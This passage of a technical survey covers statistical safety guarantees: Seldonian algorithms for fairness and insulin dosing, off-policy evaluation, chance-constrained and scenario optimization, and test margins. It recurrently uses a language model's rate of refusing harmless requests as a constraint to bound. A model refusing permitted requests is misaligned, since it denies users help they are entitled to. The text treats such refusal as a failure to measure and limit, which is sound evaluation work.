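An algorithm is strictly Seldonian only if its bound is valid, as Hoeffding's inequality is. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average is exactly normally distributed. Algorithms that use Student's t or the bootstrap are quasi-Seldonian.

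To compare the two, the researchers made up a population of job applicants in two groups and predicted each applicant's ability from a résumé score. The constraint required the groups' average prediction errors to differ by at most 0.1, on a scale from −3 to 3. They ran each algorithm 200 times at each data size.

The version with Hoeffding's inequality never returned a predictor that broke the limit, but it needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a predictor more than half the time. The version with the t bound needed about 10,000, and its violation rate stayed below the permitted 5%. The strict guarantee thus required about thirty times as much data and gave far more protection than the user had asked for.

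Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate versions partly on the grounds that medical researchers use the same statistics for high-risk decisions. But a user may not know which false assumption an algorithm makes, so they want designers to state their assumptions. They also argue that restricting a t-based algorithm to normal data doesn't make it fully Seldonian, because real data are never exactly normal.

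The approximation matters less in large samples. For averages over thousands of students, the t bound is likely to be very accurate.

### Predicting student grades

The main regression experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade (from 0 to 4) over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance-exam scores. The constraint limited the difference between the average prediction errors for women and men to 0.05 grade points, with δ = 5%. The algorithm could still predict higher grades for one sex, as long as it did not systematically overrate that sex relative to the other.

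The table gives the average overprediction for women minus the average overprediction for men. A negative number means the method underrated women relative to men.

| Method | Difference in average error |
|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Regression with a penalty, weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Regression with a penalty, weight 1.0 | −0.04 |
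| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, weight 1.0 | 0.01 |

The penalty worked only with the larger weight, which the user would have had to find. The quasi-Seldonian versions met the limit with either weight or none, but their prediction errors were slightly larger overall.

The researchers trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and never got No Solution Found. However, the training sets were almost identical, so this was close to a single experiment. It shows that the method can remove a real bias from a large dataset, but gives little evidence of how often the method would fail.

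To test that properly, the researchers ran a second experiment in which classifiers predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. For each definition and data size, they drew 250 random training sets and checked the resulting classifiers on a larger set of the remaining students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers violated the fairness constraint in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Standard classifiers usually violated it, and two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each failed on at least one definition.

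Some of this was expected, because neither of those methods was built for all five definitions. But with little data, they often returned unfair classifiers even under definitions they were built for. They always returned a classifier, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can return No Solution Found, which cannot violate a constraint. With small training sets, the Seldonian algorithms avoided violations partly by returning No Solution Found, and their accuracy was sometimes low. With enough data, they returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best of the others.

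### Insulin doses in a simulator

People with type 1 diabetes often inject insulin before a meal. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does harm over the long term, and too much can make it dangerously low. A simple dose calculator uses this formula:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. Thomas and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could improve them for one simulated adult without making low blood sugar worse. They used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials.

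A hypothetical physician first proposes a range for each setting, from 8.5 to 11 for CR and from 10 to 15 for CF. On each simulated day, the patient eats three meals of random size and uses settings drawn at random from those ranges. The algorithm then chooses among 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. The objective rewards blood sugar close to the target and penalizes low readings twice as heavily as high ones. The constraint requires a measure of low blood sugar to be no worse than under the physician's original ranges.

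This algorithm does not split the data, because there are only 27 options, all fixed in advance. It computes a bound for every option, plus one for the original ranges, and divides δ among the 28 bounds so that all 28 hold at once about 95% of the time. It then picks the option with the best estimated objective among those that pass. To evaluate an option, it essentially averages the days whose random settings fell inside it, using a rough model of the patient to reduce noise. The bounds are t bounds, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

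The baseline made the same estimates but chose the option with the best objective. With little data, it often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made it more common in 200 trials at each data size. No violations in 200 trials gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the violation rate, well below 5%.

The protection had little downside in this case. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement after a month of data and always did after about five months. It began to return solutions frequently at around 75 days, roughly when the baseline's violation rate fell below 5%. Before then, it mostly left the settings unchanged, while the baseline often changed them based on too little data.

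Both algorithms increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a constraint on high blood sugar instead. The algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials, which was correct because each of the 27 options either broke the new constraint or worsened the objective.

They also repeated the tests on all ten adults in the simulator, under four constraints, and report violation rates well below 5%. Each combination of adult and constraint is weaker evidence on its own, because it had only 32 trials, which give an upper bound of 8.9% on the violation rate even with no violations. The researchers present the study as a demonstration of the method, not as a treatment ready for patients.

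### Testing a policy on another policy's records

The insulin calculator is a small example of *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in a sequence of decisions. Testing a new policy's safety by running it may cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of what happened under an old policy to estimate how the new one would perform. In early work, the constraint was that the new policy's performance must not fall below a chosen baseline, so the user needs a lower bound on that performance.

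Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, computed such a bound with *importance sampling*. This technique gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

weight = product over all steps of (probability of the recorded action under the new policy / its probability under the old policy)

Multiplying each record's total reward by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

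But the weights can vary enormously. Suppose a website shows one of two adverts on each of 20 visits. The old policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the new one picks advert A with probability 0.8. A record with ten showings of each advert gets a weight of about 0.01. A record with 20 showings of A gets 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, but the old policy produces such a record only about once in a million tries. The average weight is 1, and much of that average comes from records that are missing from most samples.

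This heavy tail makes the usual guaranteed bounds too loose to be useful, because they depend on the largest possible value. Thomas and colleagues simulated 100,000 records of a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They scaled total rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted reward was over a billion, the largest observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound on performance of −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703, although the scaling already ensures that performance is at least 0.

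The solution is to cap every weighted reward at a threshold before applying an empirical Bernstein bound. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. A high threshold leaves the bound loose and a low one reduces the average too much, so the algorithm chooses the threshold on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest. For the car, the best threshold was around 100 and the resulting bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055 from an older inequality that depends on the largest observed value.

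Capping works only for lower bounds. If the records measure harm and the user needs an upper bound, a cap could hide the worst cases. The user can avoid this by scoring the absence of harm and requiring a lower bound on that score.

### From evaluation to improvement

A companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), used these bounds to choose new policies. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one candidate policy, tests it once on the other four-fifths, and returns either the candidate or No Solution Found. The Seldonian framework later extended this structure to other constraints and other kinds of learning. The paper called guaranteed algorithms "safe" and approximate ones "semi-safe".

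The researchers compared three lower bounds on simulated data with a long upper tail, using 20 to 2,000 observations and 100,000 trials. Their capped bound was never wrong, which is conservative given a permitted error rate of 5%. The t bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The error rate of a refined bootstrap bound stayed near 5% at every sample size. A sample that misses the rare large values makes an upper bound too low, but it only makes a lower bound more conservative.

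With few records, the search often settled on a policy that looked excellent on the search data and then failed the test. The paper addresses this by considering mixtures of the old policy and a new one. The algorithm sets the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the search data and checking the result on the rest. When data are scarce, this keeps the candidate close to the old policy, which the records describe best.

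The paper also proposes running the algorithm repeatedly as new records arrive. Each run has an error probability of δ, so the overall risk grows with the number of runs. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the published limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k runs from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 5%, that limit reaches 100% after 20 runs, so a long series needs a much smaller δ for each run.

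Later researchers disagreed about which bounds are practical. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses normal approximations because strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, in its view. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), bootstrap bounds can need about a tenth as much data as guaranteed ones. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) argues that Student's t is unsuitable because the variance must be estimated from the same highly variable weights. It uses a bound that requires only a finite variance and widens as the new policy moves away from the old one.

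*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) goes further and gives up importance sampling. It finds all the estimates of long-term reward that are consistent with the records, and uses the lowest and highest performance they imply as its bounds. This avoids multiplying many ratios together, but requires an assumption about how smoothly long-term reward varies between situations.

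### Decisions with a single step

The heavy tail is much less of a problem when each case involves only one decision, because the importance weight is a single ratio, 1.6 or 0.4 in the advert example, instead of a product of twenty ratios. In a *contextual bandit* problem, an algorithm sees some information about a case, chooses an action, and learns only that action's outcome. A lender, for example, never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

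Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019) developed RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for this setting, in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*. Users can write their own definitions of fairness, as in the grade experiment, but the algorithm must estimate the relevant quantities from an earlier policy's decisions. UMass Amherst reports that the researchers applied RobinHood to real data on loan repayment and repeat offending, and from an online tutorial.

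*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) later improved the bounds for such problems. Its method divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased, and its bound accounts for the bias. On synthetic and real datasets, this bound was tighter than those of its main competitors and led to better choices of policy.

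A Seldonian algorithm can certify a solution that it finds itself but, as Prinster and colleagues point out, it cannot adjust someone else's trained model to make it safe. Developers who buy a finished language model could still run the safety test on it, but if it failed, they would have to tune it further or keep their old model.

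## Chance-constrained optimization

Operations researchers have studied uncertain constraints since the 1950s, long before Seldonian algorithms. In their version, a constraint holds or fails in each individual case, and it may fail in only a small share of them. A *chance-constrained* problem has the form

minimize cost(x) subject to Pr(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x is the decision, ξ (xi) is everything random, and g is above zero when the decision violates the constraint. The *violation level* ε (epsilon) is the largest accepted share of cases in which this happens.

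Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) introduced chance-constrained optimization in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, while planning heating-oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the planners had first modelled the problem as a game against nature, with the weather as an opponent who knew the company's plans and wanted to defeat them. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather made this impossible, and shortages had already occurred. The planners therefore wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

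### Two probabilities: ε and δ

The language-model developer's limit has the same form. Here ξ is a harmless request drawn at random, the constraint fails when the model refuses it, and ε, the largest share of users' harmless requests that the model may refuse, is 5%. The accepted chance of a false pass, δ, is also 5%, but it concerns the sample used to approve the model. A smaller δ makes the approval more reliable without changing how often the model may refuse.

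The developer needs both ε and δ to be above zero. If ε were zero, the developer would have to show that the model never refuses a harmless request, which no sample can establish. A model that refuses one harmless request in 10,000 would still answer all 400 test requests 96% of the time. If δ were zero, the developer would have to be certain that the true refusal rate is at most 5%, and no sample can provide that certainty.

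Reducing ε costs much more data than reducing δ. When both are 5%, a model can pass with 59 requests and no refusals. Cutting δ to 1% raises this to 90 requests, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 135. Cutting ε to 1% while δ stays at 5% raises it to 299. The number of samples grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so researchers often choose a tiny δ, such as one in 100,000. (Many papers write β for δ, and some use δ for the violation level.)

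The original problem has no δ because it assumes that the planner knows the distribution of ξ; δ becomes necessary when the planner has only samples.

### Normal uncertainty

If the planner knows the distribution and it is normal, a linear chance constraint turns into an ordinary one. Suppose the constraint is

ξ₁x₁ + … + ξₙxₙ ≤ b

where the ξs are jointly normal. The left side is then normal too, with a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) that depend on the decision. It stays within b with probability Φ((b − m(x))/s(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is at least 1 − ε exactly when

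m(x) + z × s(x) ≤ b, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

The constraint now applies to the mean plus a margin of z standard deviations, where z is 1.645 for ε = 5% and 2.33 for ε = 1%.

The same reasoning works when the limit is random. Suppose a supplier's weekly demand for heating oil is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 thousand barrels and a standard deviation of 20 thousand. To run short in at most 5% of weeks, the supplier must stock 100 + 1.645 × 20 = 132.9 thousand barrels. To run short in at most 1%, it must stock 146.5 thousand.

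The normal confidence bound on a refusal rate also adds 1.645 standard errors to an average, but that margin covers uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the sample grows. The supplier's margin covers week-to-week variation, which remains even when the supplier knows the distribution perfectly. A supplier who estimates the mean and standard deviation from records needs extra margin for sampling error.

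*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) credits this result to Kataoka (1963). When ε is at most one half, standard software can solve the resulting problem efficiently. Geng and Xie suggest that this may be the only chance-constrained problem that is easy to solve. Engineers still use it, for instance in *Chance constrained optimization of energy intensive production as beneficial power units* (2025).

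### Single and joint constraints

Suppose the supplier has ten depots, each with the demand described above. A *single* (or individual) chance constraint limits how often one depot runs short. If every depot stocks 132.9 thousand barrels, each has enough in 95% of weeks. But if their demands are independent, all ten have enough at the same time in only 60% of weeks. A *joint* chance constraint requires all the conditions to hold together in at least 95% of cases.

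The supplier can satisfy a joint constraint by dividing ε among the depots. If each of the ten depots runs short in at most 0.5% of weeks, there is a shortage somewhere in at most 5% of weeks, however the demands are related. Each depot then needs 151.5 thousand barrels, which is almost exactly the amount required if demands are independent. But if demand always rises and falls together at all ten depots, 132.9 thousand each would be enough, and the supplier would be holding about 186 thousand barrels more than necessary. Geng and Xie note that a good division of ε is usually hard to find. Many applications use single constraints anyway because they are easier to compute.

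### Why the general problem is hard

Outside the Gaussian case, checking whether even one decision satisfies the chance constraint can be difficult, because the probability of failure is an integral over many random quantities. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, point out that this difficulty arises even for a linear constraint whose coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed. Simulation can estimate the probability, but it takes a lot of computation when ε is small.

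The search is also difficult because the permitted decisions often don't form a *convex* set. A set is convex if every point on the straight line between any two permitted decisions is also permitted. In a convex problem, an algorithm that keeps making small improvements will reach the best solution.

Chance constraints can make even very simple problems nonconvex. Suppose cold spells raise demand by 10 thousand barrels in the north in 10% of weeks, and by the same amount in the south in a different 10%. The supplier accepts shortages in at most 10% of weeks. It can hold 10 thousand extra barrels in the north and accept the southern shortages, or do the reverse. But if it holds 5 thousand extra in each place, halfway between these plans, it runs short during every cold spell, which is 20% of weeks.

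The planner therefore has to choose which sampled cases are allowed to fail. With 400 cases and 20 permitted failures, there are more than 10³³ possible choices. Geng and Xie cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution whose cost is within any fixed factor of the optimum.

### The scenario approach

In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) avoid this choice with the *scenario approach*. It draws N independent samples of ξ, called scenarios, and finds the decision that minimizes the objective while satisfying the constraint in all of them. The problem stays convex if the objective, the other restrictions, and the constraint for each value of ξ are convex. The planner needs to be able to sample from the distribution but doesn't need to know it.

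With one depot, the method sets the stock at the highest demand in N sampled weeks. The true shortage rate exceeds ε only if all N sampled demands fall below the (1 − ε) quantile of demand, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε and δ are both 5%, the supplier needs 59 sampled weeks to bring this probability below δ, the same number as in a test with no failures.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extended this to problems with d decision variables. If V is the true share of cases in which the solution fails, then

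Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right side is the binomial probability of fewer than d failures in N trials, when each trial fails with probability ε. For d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The proof depends on *support constraints*, the scenarios whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them, and they determine the solution. The solution also satisfies all the other scenarios, which had no influence on it. These serve much the same purpose as held-out data, although the planner does not know in advance which ones they will be.

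For a supplier who sets ten stock levels, d is 10. Each scenario is one week's demand at all ten depots, so the method handles the joint constraint and any correlation between depots without extra work. A simple formula that is slightly too cautious gives the number of scenarios:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 40 × (4.605 + 10) = 584.2, so the supplier needs 585 scenarios. Solving the binomial formula directly gives 371.

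Earlier bounds were much looser. Campi and Garatti illustrate the difference with 1,650 random points in a plane and the narrowest strip that contains them all. Three numbers define the strip, and the new formula gives 99.999% confidence that the strip covers at least 99% of the distribution. The older formula gave a confidence of −47.4, which is meaningless. Nemirovski and Shapiro had calculated from an earlier bound that a problem with 200 variables, and ε and δ both at 1%, would need 285,063 scenarios. The binomial formula requires about 23,400.

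The formula is exact for problems that always have d support constraints, so no tighter formula holds in general. Ensuring that failures are rare therefore still requires many scenarios. With ten variables and δ at one in 100,000, the number rises from 581 at ε = 5% to 29,513 at ε = 0.1%. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) is a recent attempt to deal with rare failures.

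The method is also conservative, since it requires success in every scenario even though the planner would accept some failures. If the supplier's problem always has ten support constraints, the solution from 371 scenarios fails in 2.7% of cases on average, about half of the permitted 5%. Adding scenarios strengthens the guarantee but makes the solution more expensive.

If a problem has fewer support constraints than variables, the planner can get a tighter bound on V by counting the support constraints after solving it. Geng and Xie recommend this where data are scarce, as in medical experiments. In control engineering, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses the original version, with sampled disturbances as scenarios.

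### Allowing some samples to fail

A planner can reduce the cost by ignoring the most demanding scenarios. In later work on "sampling and discarding", Campi and Garatti showed how many scenarios the planner may drop. With N samples, k of them discarded, the guarantee holds if

C(k + d − 1, k) × Pr(at most k + d − 1 failures in N trials, each with probability ε) ≤ δ

With one variable, the first factor is 1 and the condition becomes the exact binomial test. If ε and δ are both 5%, a supplier with 400 sampled weeks may discard the 12 weeks with the highest demand and stock enough for the thirteenth-highest.

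In *sample average approximation*, the planner permits a share α of the N samples to fail, and the solver chooses which ones as part of the optimization. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) reviews the usual technique, which adds a variable for each sample that is 1 if the sample is allowed to fail and 0 if it isn't. The sum of these variables may be at most αN. The problem is no longer convex, but modern solvers can handle many such problems.

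Setting α equal to ε is risky, as Dumouchelle and colleagues found in the packing problem. Luedtke and Ahmed (2008), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, instead set α below ε. If there are K possible decisions, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ every decision that passes on the sample truly satisfies the constraint, provided that

N ≥ ln(K/δ) / (2(ε − α)²)

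Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a given bad decision passes, and adding these bounds over at most K bad decisions gives the formula. The formula does not require convexity, and it covers every decision that passes, so the planner can stop at a good solution without finding the best one.

For 1,000 possible delivery plans, ε = 5%, α = 2.5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 9,211 samples. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose here, and a sharper binomial bound reduces the number to under 1,500. If the planner allows no failures in the sample, 225 samples are enough, but the chosen plan will probably cost more.

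The same method roughly estimates how much the caution adds to the cost. When α equals ε, the solution found on the sample costs no more than the true optimum at least about half the time. If the planner repeats this on ten independent samples, the lowest of the ten costs is therefore almost certainly (99.9%) no higher than the true optimum. The cautious solution then exceeds the true optimum by at most the difference between its cost and that lowest cost. Luedtke and Ahmed consider this estimate most useful when ε is around 1% or 5%, because a planner who accepts that many failures probably cares about cost. When ε is one in a million, finding any safe solution may be enough.

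### Counting failures or measuring them

A chance constraint treats a shortage of one barrel the same as a shortage of 50,000. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* criticized the approach as "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and compared it with stochastic programming with recourse. In that method, the planner minimizes the expected total cost, including the cost of correcting each failure, such as buying emergency oil.

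This objection is strong when planners can estimate those costs. A supplier who knows the price of emergency oil has little reason to choose 5% arbitrarily. But some failures are hard to price, and a limit on how often they happen may be easier to agree on and check.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of g over the worst fraction ε of cases. Requiring CVaR to be at most zero guarantees the chance constraint and takes some account of the size of failures. If the average over the worst 5% of cases is at most zero, then g is at most zero in the mildest of those cases, and so in every case outside the worst 5%. The constraint therefore holds at least 95% of the time.

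CVaR also makes the problem easier to solve. A chance constraint effectively charges 1 for every failure and 0 for every success, and this sudden jump is what destroys convexity. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex charge that is never lower:

max(0, 1 + g/t), for some t > 0

The average penalty is at least the probability of failure, so keeping the average at or below ε satisfies the chance constraint. With the best choice of t, this condition becomes conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) ≤ 0. No other penalty in a broad class of convex functions gives a tighter approximation.

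For the single depot, the worst 5% of weeks have an average demand 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The CVaR constraint therefore requires 141.3 thousand barrels instead of 132.9, and the supplier runs short in about 2% of weeks. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) is part of the research on reducing this excess caution.

CVaR is a poor fit for a yes-or-no metric such as refusal. If a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0, only a model that never refuses has a CVaR of zero. Estimating CVaR from a sample also brings back sampling error. Geng and Xie warn that a decision meeting the CVaR constraint on a sample may still break the chance constraint. They add that nobody had worked out exactly how many samples would prevent this.

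### Guarding against the wrong distribution

Assumptions about the distribution can replace a large number of samples. Suppose a constraint depends on a sum of independent random terms with mean zero, and the planner knows only the range of each. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe a margin for this case:

√(2 ln(1/ε)) × √(sum of the squared maximum sizes of the terms)

The first factor rises only from 2.4 to 5.3 when ε falls from 5% to one in a million. With δ at 5%, the scenario approach would need about three million samples for the smaller ε, even with a single variable. However, the margin is valid only if the terms are independent and stay within their ranges.

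A *distributionally robust* chance constraint must hold for every distribution in a chosen set, so the planner only has to assume that the set includes the true one. One common set contains all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation. For a linear constraint, the margin is then √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, or 4.36 at ε = 5%, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution.

Another set contains every distribution within a chosen *Wasserstein distance* of the observed sample. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the set is large enough to include the true distribution with probability 1 − δ, the decision satisfies the chance constraint with at least that probability. With more data, a smaller set is enough.

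These problems are often still not convex, so *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2018) replaces the chance constraint with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For a single constraint, *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) shows that the worst-case CVaR is the best approximation within a simple family.

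The table compares the stock one depot needs under these methods when ε is 5% and demand is in fact normally distributed. The scenario figures are averages because the result depends on which weeks the supplier samples.

| Method | What the supplier must know | Stock, thousand barrels | Weeks with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | The exact normal distribution | 132.9 | 5% |
| CVaR | The exact distribution | 141.3 | 2.0% |
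| Scenario approach, δ = 5% | 59 independent samples | about 146 | 1.7% |
| Distributionally robust | The mean and standard deviation | 187.2 | under 0.001% |

The robust method stocks more than necessary here because demand is normal. For some other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, a stock noticeably smaller than the robust one would run short more than 5% of the time.

### Why neural networks need a separate test

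The scenario guarantee depends on convexity, which limits the number of support constraints to d, the number of decision variables. Without convexity, even a problem with one decision variable can have any number of support constraints, and the optimizer can find a solution that satisfies the sampled constraints by luck.

Suppose a developer chooses among 5,000 numbered versions of a model, with the version number as the only decision variable. Each version refuses a different random half of all harmless requests. A given version has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering all ten sampled requests, so the search will find at least one version that does 99% of the time. In a convex problem with one variable and ten samples, a solution that violates its constraint half the time would turn up only about once in 1,000 runs.

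Researchers have extended the guarantee to some problems that are not convex. If a problem has b yes-or-no variables and is convex once they are fixed, it is a union of at most 2ᵇ convex problems. *Exploiting structure of chance constrained programs via submodularity* (2018) therefore multiplies the error probability by up to 2ᵇ. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) applies the method to deciding which power plants to switch on, and shows that it can sometimes work without convexity.

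None of this helps much with a neural network, because its output is a highly non-convex function of its parameters. Luedtke and Ahmed's argument for a finite list of decisions still applies, since a computer stores each parameter with a limited number of digits. But for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the argument would require more than 200 billion sampled requests, all without a refusal.

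Developers of neural networks therefore usually rely on a test with held-out data, as Seldonian algorithms do. Geng and Xie describe the exact binomial bound as a way to check a decision from any source, whereas the scenario guarantee covers only solutions produced by the scenario approach. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, 90 held-out requests without a refusal are enough, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

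A separate test can also be useful in convex problems. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* alternates between solving a scenario problem and testing the solution on new samples until a solution passes. Each attempt can use fewer scenarios than a single run would need to provide a guarantee, but the planner may need more than one attempt. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the number of support constraints with the test results to get a tighter bound than the scenario solution alone gives.

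## Safety margins applied during the search

As with Seldonian algorithms, a search that targets the limit itself will usually produce a model that fails the held-out test. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 5% passes the exact test on 400 requests only 3.6% of the time. The search therefore has to replace the limit c with c − m, where m is the safety margin.

Aiming at the limit works badly even without a later test. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) studies classifiers whose false alarm rate must stay below a limit. In a simulation, the researchers chose classifiers so that the measured rate met the limit, but the true rate met it for only about half of them. Measuring the rate by cross-validation didn't help.

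### How large the margin should be

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single result and n the number of test requests, so the standard error is σ/√n. With a normal bound, the model passes if its measured rate p̂ satisfies

p̂ ≤ c − z(δ) × σ/√n

where z(δ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ (1.645 for 5%).

A model whose true rate is exactly at this cut-off passes only about half the time. To pass with probability 1 − β, the true rate has to be a further z(β) standard errors lower. The total margin is

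m = (z(δ) + z(β)) × σ/√n

For a pass probability of 80%, z(β) is 0.84 and the margin is about 2.5 standard errors. The z(δ) term limits false passes, while the z(β) term only keeps the developer from rejecting good models too often.

For a refusal rate, σ depends on the rate itself. It is 0.22 at a rate of 5% and 0.16 at 2.5%. A sample-size formula in NIST's statistics handbook handles this by using the rate at the limit for the first part and the target rate for the second. Solving it for the margin gives 1.645 × 1.09 + 0.84 × 0.79 ≈ 2.5 percentage points, so the search should aim for a true rate of about 2.5%. The exact binomial test, which allows at most 12 refusals in 400, gives nearly the same answer:

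| True refusal rate | Margin, percentage points | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 0 | 3.6% |
| 4.0% | 1.0 | 19% |
| 3.0% | 2.0 | 58% |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 79% |
| 2.0% | 3.0 | 94% |

The search can't observe the true rate, though. If it estimates the rate from another 400 requests, the error in that estimate adds to the error in the test, so the search should aim for a measured rate of about 2.3%. It needs an even larger margin if it compares many candidates, because of the winner's curse.

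### Fixed and adaptive margins

The simplest margin is a fixed number, such as 2.5 points inside every limit. This suits the refusal rate, but the developer may also require that at most 40% of answers contain an unnecessary warning. That metric is much noisier (σ is about 0.49) and needs a margin of 6.1 points, so a model aimed at 37.5% would pass only about one time in four.

When a metric is precise, a 2.5-point margin gives up performance for almost no benefit. For example, if disclaimers may take up at most 10% of an answer on average, and this share has a standard deviation of 5 points between answers, a margin of 0.6 points is enough.

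A fixed margin also has no stated error probability. Suppose the developer skips the confidence bound and approves any model with a measured refusal rate of 4% or less. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass 44% of the time if measured on 100 requests, 21% on 400, and 0.2% on 4,000.

A margin set as a multiple of the standard error adjusts to both the noise and the sample size. Some Seldonian algorithms use such a margin when they double the allowance. This sets z(β) equal to z(δ), for a nominal pass probability of 95%, although the real probability is somewhat lower when refusals are rare. The margin has the same weakness as the normal bound, because it is zero if the model happens to refuse nothing in the search data.

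The developer can also tune the margin by running the search with several margins and checking, on data used in neither the search nor the final test, which ones yield models that would pass. Tuning accounts for errors that the formula leaves out, but it requires extra data and several searches, and it provides no guarantee by itself.

Choosing a single threshold is a special case that does come with a guarantee. Suppose a filter scores every request and refuses those above a threshold. The method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* ranks the scores of data left out of training and calculates the exact probability that a threshold at each rank breaks the limit. With 400 harmless requests and 5% for both the limit and δ, the threshold goes at the thirteenth-highest score, just as the oil supplier with 400 sampled weeks could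 stock enough for the thirteenth-highest demand. No further test is necessary, because the data are used only to choose one number from options already ordered by score.

When data arrive during the search, the margin can start wide and shrink. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) does this in reinforcement learning, for a system whose behavior isn't known in advance. One of its two algorithms uses only policies that look safe under pessimistic estimates, and with high probability it never breaks the limit. The other adds a safety margin to the limit in each episode, which needs less computation but breaks the limit in early episodes. For both, the total reward lost over K episodes grows roughly with √K, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero.

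### Guard bands in measurement standards

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they inspect parts with imperfect instruments. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, distinguishes the *tolerance limit* on a part's true value from the *acceptance limit* on its measured value. The gap between them is the *guard band*. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology produced the text and still lists it as its guidance on conformity (JCGM, 2023).

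Without a guard band, the decision on a part measured right at the limit has a 50% chance of being wrong. A common rule is to set the band at twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If the errors are normally distributed, an accepted part then has at most a 2.3% chance of being out of tolerance. In the refusal test, a band of two standard errors would allow 11 refusals instead of 12.

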